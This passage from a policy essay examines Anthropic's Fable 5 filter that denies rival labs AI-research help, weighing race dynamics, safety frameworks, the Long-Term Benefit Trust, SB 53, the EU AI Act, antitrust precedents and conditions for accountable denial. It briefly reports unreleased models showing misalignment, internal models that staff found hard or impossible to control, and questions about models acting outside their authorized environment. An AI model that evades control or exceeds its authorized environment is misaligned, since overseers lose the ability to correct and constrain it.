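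But the last row describes the race that defenders of denial worry about most, and probably the one Anthropic is in. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether a competitor is close. In July it clarified that AI greatly speeding up research would not cross the threshold if other factors slowed progress by as much. Even if Anthropic agreed with METR's Ajeya Cotra that it had already crossed the threshold, it would need "clear evidence" that OpenAI was not about to cross it too.

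Anthropic's progress on its safety goals is a more direct test of how it uses its time. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate research by early 2027, and that it expected to meet most of its goals by then. As of May 2026, it planned to have comprehensive records of its internal AI development by 1 January 2027 and a broad security upgrade by July. It had also postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May to September to free people for that upgrade. If METR is right that the pace of progress had doubled by October, progress sped up before these protections were in place.

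### OpenAI's pause and Google's record

Events in August 2026 gave some indication of what a leading developer does when a rival slows down. OpenAI was already delaying its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Four days later, OpenAI paused some of its model work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

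Anthropic did not respond by slowing down too. That counts against the premise that a leader will use extra room for safety, although Anthropic's reason was that it considered its safeguards good enough. It did adopt modest delays in November. The August gap was also short. By 1 September, OpenAI had announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest cybersecurity capabilities initially limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

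OpenAI's pause shows that a company can slow down while a competitor keeps going, at least briefly and after a serious incident. Its staff may have influenced the decision. Several senior safety employees had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. He expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts lasted.

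Google has a less reassuring record on disclosure. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, a short summary of a model's testing and limits. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking an international safety pledge. In September 2025, Google extended its Frontier Safety Framework to require safety reviews of large internal deployments once a model reaches the framework's thresholds for AI research. This is a sensible rule for a company with a private lead, but Google does the reviews itself.

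OpenAI and Google had also made their safety frameworks partly conditional on what competitors did, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. All three companies' frameworks therefore allow them to be less careful if others are. This is roughly what the race models predict, and it is a reason to expect better conduct from a leader whose rivals are far behind and not to rely on promises a company made before the race became close.

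### What the companies admit and what their staff fear

Anthropic has published unflattering information about itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging.

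Anthropic later had a Claude model search these conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In its August Risk Report, the company described the failure and corrected its February report, raising its estimate of the risk its models had posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

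The reports are evidence of candor, because a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have kept quiet. But Anthropic chooses what to leave out. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft against internal documents. Anthropic then published the model's criticisms that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident especially informative about alignment. It called these criticisms fair but kept the redaction.

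Competitors can also help reveal a leader's failures. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, points out in a letter to Amodei that the first of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If denial eventually left Anthropic with no comparable rivals, Anthropic would lose this source of warnings.

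*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people told Mills about models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

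The sources were anonymous, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree. But Fortune (2026) had already quoted a researcher who resigned from Anthropic as saying that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies kept building because they faced commercial pressure and feared less responsible competitors.

If the employees are right about the danger, keeping the models internal would protect the public from misuse and some accidents. It would also be the strongest form of denial a company can choose, even if the company sincerely chose it for safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company would still need to control a model that its staff used every day.

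### Checks inside the company

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so when the August report came out, even though that report covered Model 2 and several safety failures. METR was reviewing the section on automated research anyway, which may have made a further review seem less urgent.

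The demand would compel less than it might appear, because Anthropic can satisfy it with a private review by someone who cannot block a model. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision about a risk assessment. The board and the Trust must approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous too. The board also approves changes to the policy, and it must consult the Trust but does not need its approval.

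The Trust's greatest power is therefore over the board, but that power may be hard to use in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after almost the entire staff threatened to leave. Trustees who tried to replace directors over a disputed safety decision could face similar pressure from staff, and now from public shareholders too.

Employees can resign, report violations anonymously or speak publicly about safety. But as internal research becomes more sensitive, fewer of them see the whole record. Since July, Anthropic has promised to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Before that, it had to show the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff.

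Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. A laboratory that the Fable 5 filter shuts out has no standing with any of these bodies.

### Transparency laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

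Model 2 would fall under these rules even if no customer ever used it. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, and the law gives it no power to stop a company from using a model. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies planning record-breaking share sales.

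SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage, mostly from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company that pulled irreversibly ahead of everyone else without causing such harm would have nothing to report. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the safeguards Anthropic plans for automated research do not address the concentration of power.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger sanctions but covers internal models less clearly. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describes how. A company gives the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model by the time it puts the model on the European market, and usually has to involve independent evaluators. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover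 and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

A model that never reaches the market may escape most of these rules. The Act exempts research and development before release, and one of its recitals excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others. Model 2 writes code and produces data for a company whose products are other models, so lawyers could dispute whether its work is essential to those products. If the exemption applies, keeping a model internal both denies rivals access and reduces European oversight.

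Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain roughly what the company would have to tell California and the EU anyway. The difference is that the public can read much of the Risk Reports. A single member of Congress can ask for more but cannot compel an answer. Casar wrote that Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of his questions, including one about how often internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environment.

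### The White House auditors

In September 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors will start without knowing exactly what to check.

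An outside auditor could supply much of what SB 53 leaves out, especially if it can examine models that never reach customers. But the companies hire the auditors, and a company that misses a voluntary deadline breaks no law. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warns that companies may choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases.

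The same framework would give evaluators unredacted reports and access to a developer's most capable models, and let them publish their disagreements. METR has done some of this at Anthropic, but only because the company allowed it.

### Competition law

Nobody seems to have brought a competition case over the Fable 5 filter, so any prediction has to rely on older cases. A company can normally choose its customers, but American and European courts sometimes make an exception when a dominant company refuses to deal with a competitor.

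The leading American case for a duty to deal is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company then ended the joint ticket and refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales to hurt its smaller rival and had no good business reason for doing so.

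In *Trinko* (2004), the Court made such claims much harder to win. The telephone company Verizon had allegedly given competitors poor access to its network, but the Court found no antitrust violation and placed *Aspen* near the outer limit of liability. Verizon had not dealt with these competitors voluntarily, and it did not sell the service in question to the public. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment, and it saw less need for antitrust law where a regulator was already supervising access.

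Anthropic's position resembles *Aspen* in some ways. It sells Fable 5 to the public at a list price, and it supplied OpenAI with Claude until August 2025. But its terms have long forbidden customers to build competing models. More importantly, a claim like the one in *Aspen* would require Anthropic to have monopoly power, which American courts rarely find in a company with less than half the market. Because OpenAI and Google sell comparable models, the claim would probably fail on that requirement.

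The European test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that the refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, it lacked an objective justification, and the network was indispensable, with no realistic substitute. A laboratory that can buy from OpenAI or download Kimi would struggle to show that Fable 5 is indispensable. But the legal case against Anthropic would become much stronger if its refusal worked so well that rivals had nowhere else to go.

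In 2025 the Court of Justice relaxed the rule for platforms. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars run on Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that access need not be indispensable if the company developed the platform for others to use. Google could still justify a refusal by showing that the app would compromise the platform's security. An AI laboratory could argue that Anthropic likewise developed Fable 5 for other businesses to use. Anthropic could reply that it gives these businesses access and refuses only one kind of work.

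A safety justification would be easier to defend if the access itself were dangerous, as it would be if someone could use a model to write an attack on a power grid. Anthropic's worry about less careful laboratories is more remote, because it concerns what a competitor might later build. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns defended its treatment of competing nail makers by claiming that their nails were unsafe. The European court replied that a dominant company should not remove products it considers dangerous, because that is the job of public authorities.

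American courts have also rejected the idea that competition itself is unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent dangerous buildings. That case concerned an agreement among competitors, so it matters most if the leading AI companies agree to refuse help with AI research. Judges give a company acting alone more freedom, but an opposing lawyer would still use Anthropic's changing explanations for its filter to suggest that the filter was really meant to restrain competitors.

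Courts are also slow. About seven years passed between the end of the joint ski ticket and the Supreme Court's judgment, and the Android Auto dispute took about as long. An AI laboratory that won after seven years would get access to an obsolete model. Competition law is better suited to deterring an obvious abuse or breaking up a lasting monopoly than to restoring access during a race.

### When the regulator is also a customer

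Only a government could quickly force a leading developer to change course, as one showed by taking Fable 5 offline in June. But governments also buy AI for their own purposes. In early 2026, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

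Anthropic kept its restrictions at considerable cost, which is some of the best evidence that it can put principle before revenue. But the government used its power as a customer against Anthropic, which was trying to limit what officials could do with AI, and a willing competitor made that pressure more effective.

Over time, a check of this kind could become a partnership. If the government must approve each frontier model and its security agencies get early access, the agencies may come to depend on abilities that nobody else has, and the developer may come to depend on approvals and contracts. Both would then gain from keeping other laboratories and the public from using the best model. The government would still supervise the developer, but it would have little reason to object to denial and perhaps a reason to extend it. People who fear AI-enabled coups worry about such a combination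 of private capability and state power.

Secrecy makes this harder to detect. In August, Axios reported that the details of the government's voluntary review of frontier models were not public. After the June shutdown, investors and executives complained that officials were making ad hoc decisions about access, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build a business "when there's a moving target".

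Anthropic's framework proposes rules that would make political favoritism harder. An agency could act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. It might have to go to court to impose a remedy, with a fast procedure for emergencies. It would hold equally capable models to the same standards and could not favor a developer for unrelated reasons. But a court can do little if the developer and the agency agree and nobody else has a right to be heard. Giving that right to laboratories that are refused access would help, as would keeping the agency separate from the departments that buy AI.

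### Conditions for accountable denial

Anthropic's filter already meets some conditions that would make denial easier to hold to account:

| Condition | The Fable 5 filter in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | A list of topics, but no standard of safety that would earn a laboratory access |
| Visible refusals | Yes, with a label for the reason, but no figures on how often they happen |
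| Appeal | No program for AI researchers |
| Expiry date | None |
| Outside decision-maker | None |
| Equal limits on internal use | A 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones |

If Anthropic refuses other laboratories access because their safeguards are weaker, its criteria for access should be about safeguards. Anthropic could start with the duties it wants the law to impose on developers, such as regular risk reports, independent evaluation and good security, and give access to any laboratory that meets them. If it still refused such a laboratory, everyone would know it had another reason. Criteria based on nationality would need a separate justification from a government.

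A user who sees a refusal learns what happened to one request. To judge the policy, outsiders also need to know how often the filter is triggered, by what kinds of customers, and how often it is wrong. Anthropic says it has measured the false positive rate, so publishing it would take little effort.

Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and the same rule would suit an outside panel for appeals. The panel would need enough technical knowledge to distinguish a university's training run from the early stage of a frontier model. It could hear confidential evidence from both sides without showing either side the other's research.

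If the filter had an expiry date, Anthropic would have to justify it again as models improve elsewhere. Open-weight models follow closely on public tests, so by the time a filter lapsed after, say, six months, rivals could often download a free model nearly as good as the one it protected. An outside body could renew the filter if the withheld model was still much better at AI research.

Neither the developer nor its largest government customer should set the criteria. The agency in Anthropic's framework is one candidate, although Congress would first have to create it. Until then, Anthropic could let the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint a panel and promise to follow the panel's decisions on access. That outside control would be weak, since the board could change the rules, but stronger than a review that the Trust has never requested.

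Equal limits on internal use would set the leader back most. Applied in full, they would bar Anthropic's researchers from using Fable 5 for anything the filter blocks, which would come close to a pause on AI-assisted frontier research. As a first step, Anthropic could run the same classifier on its own staff's requests and publish how often it flags one. Outsiders would then have some idea of how much research help the company was keeping for itself.

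A stronger rule could tie how long a developer may deny rivals help with AI research to how long it waited before using the model for such research itself. If the limit were three times the wait, Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow it six weeks of denial. To deny rivals help for nine months, it would have to wait 90 days.
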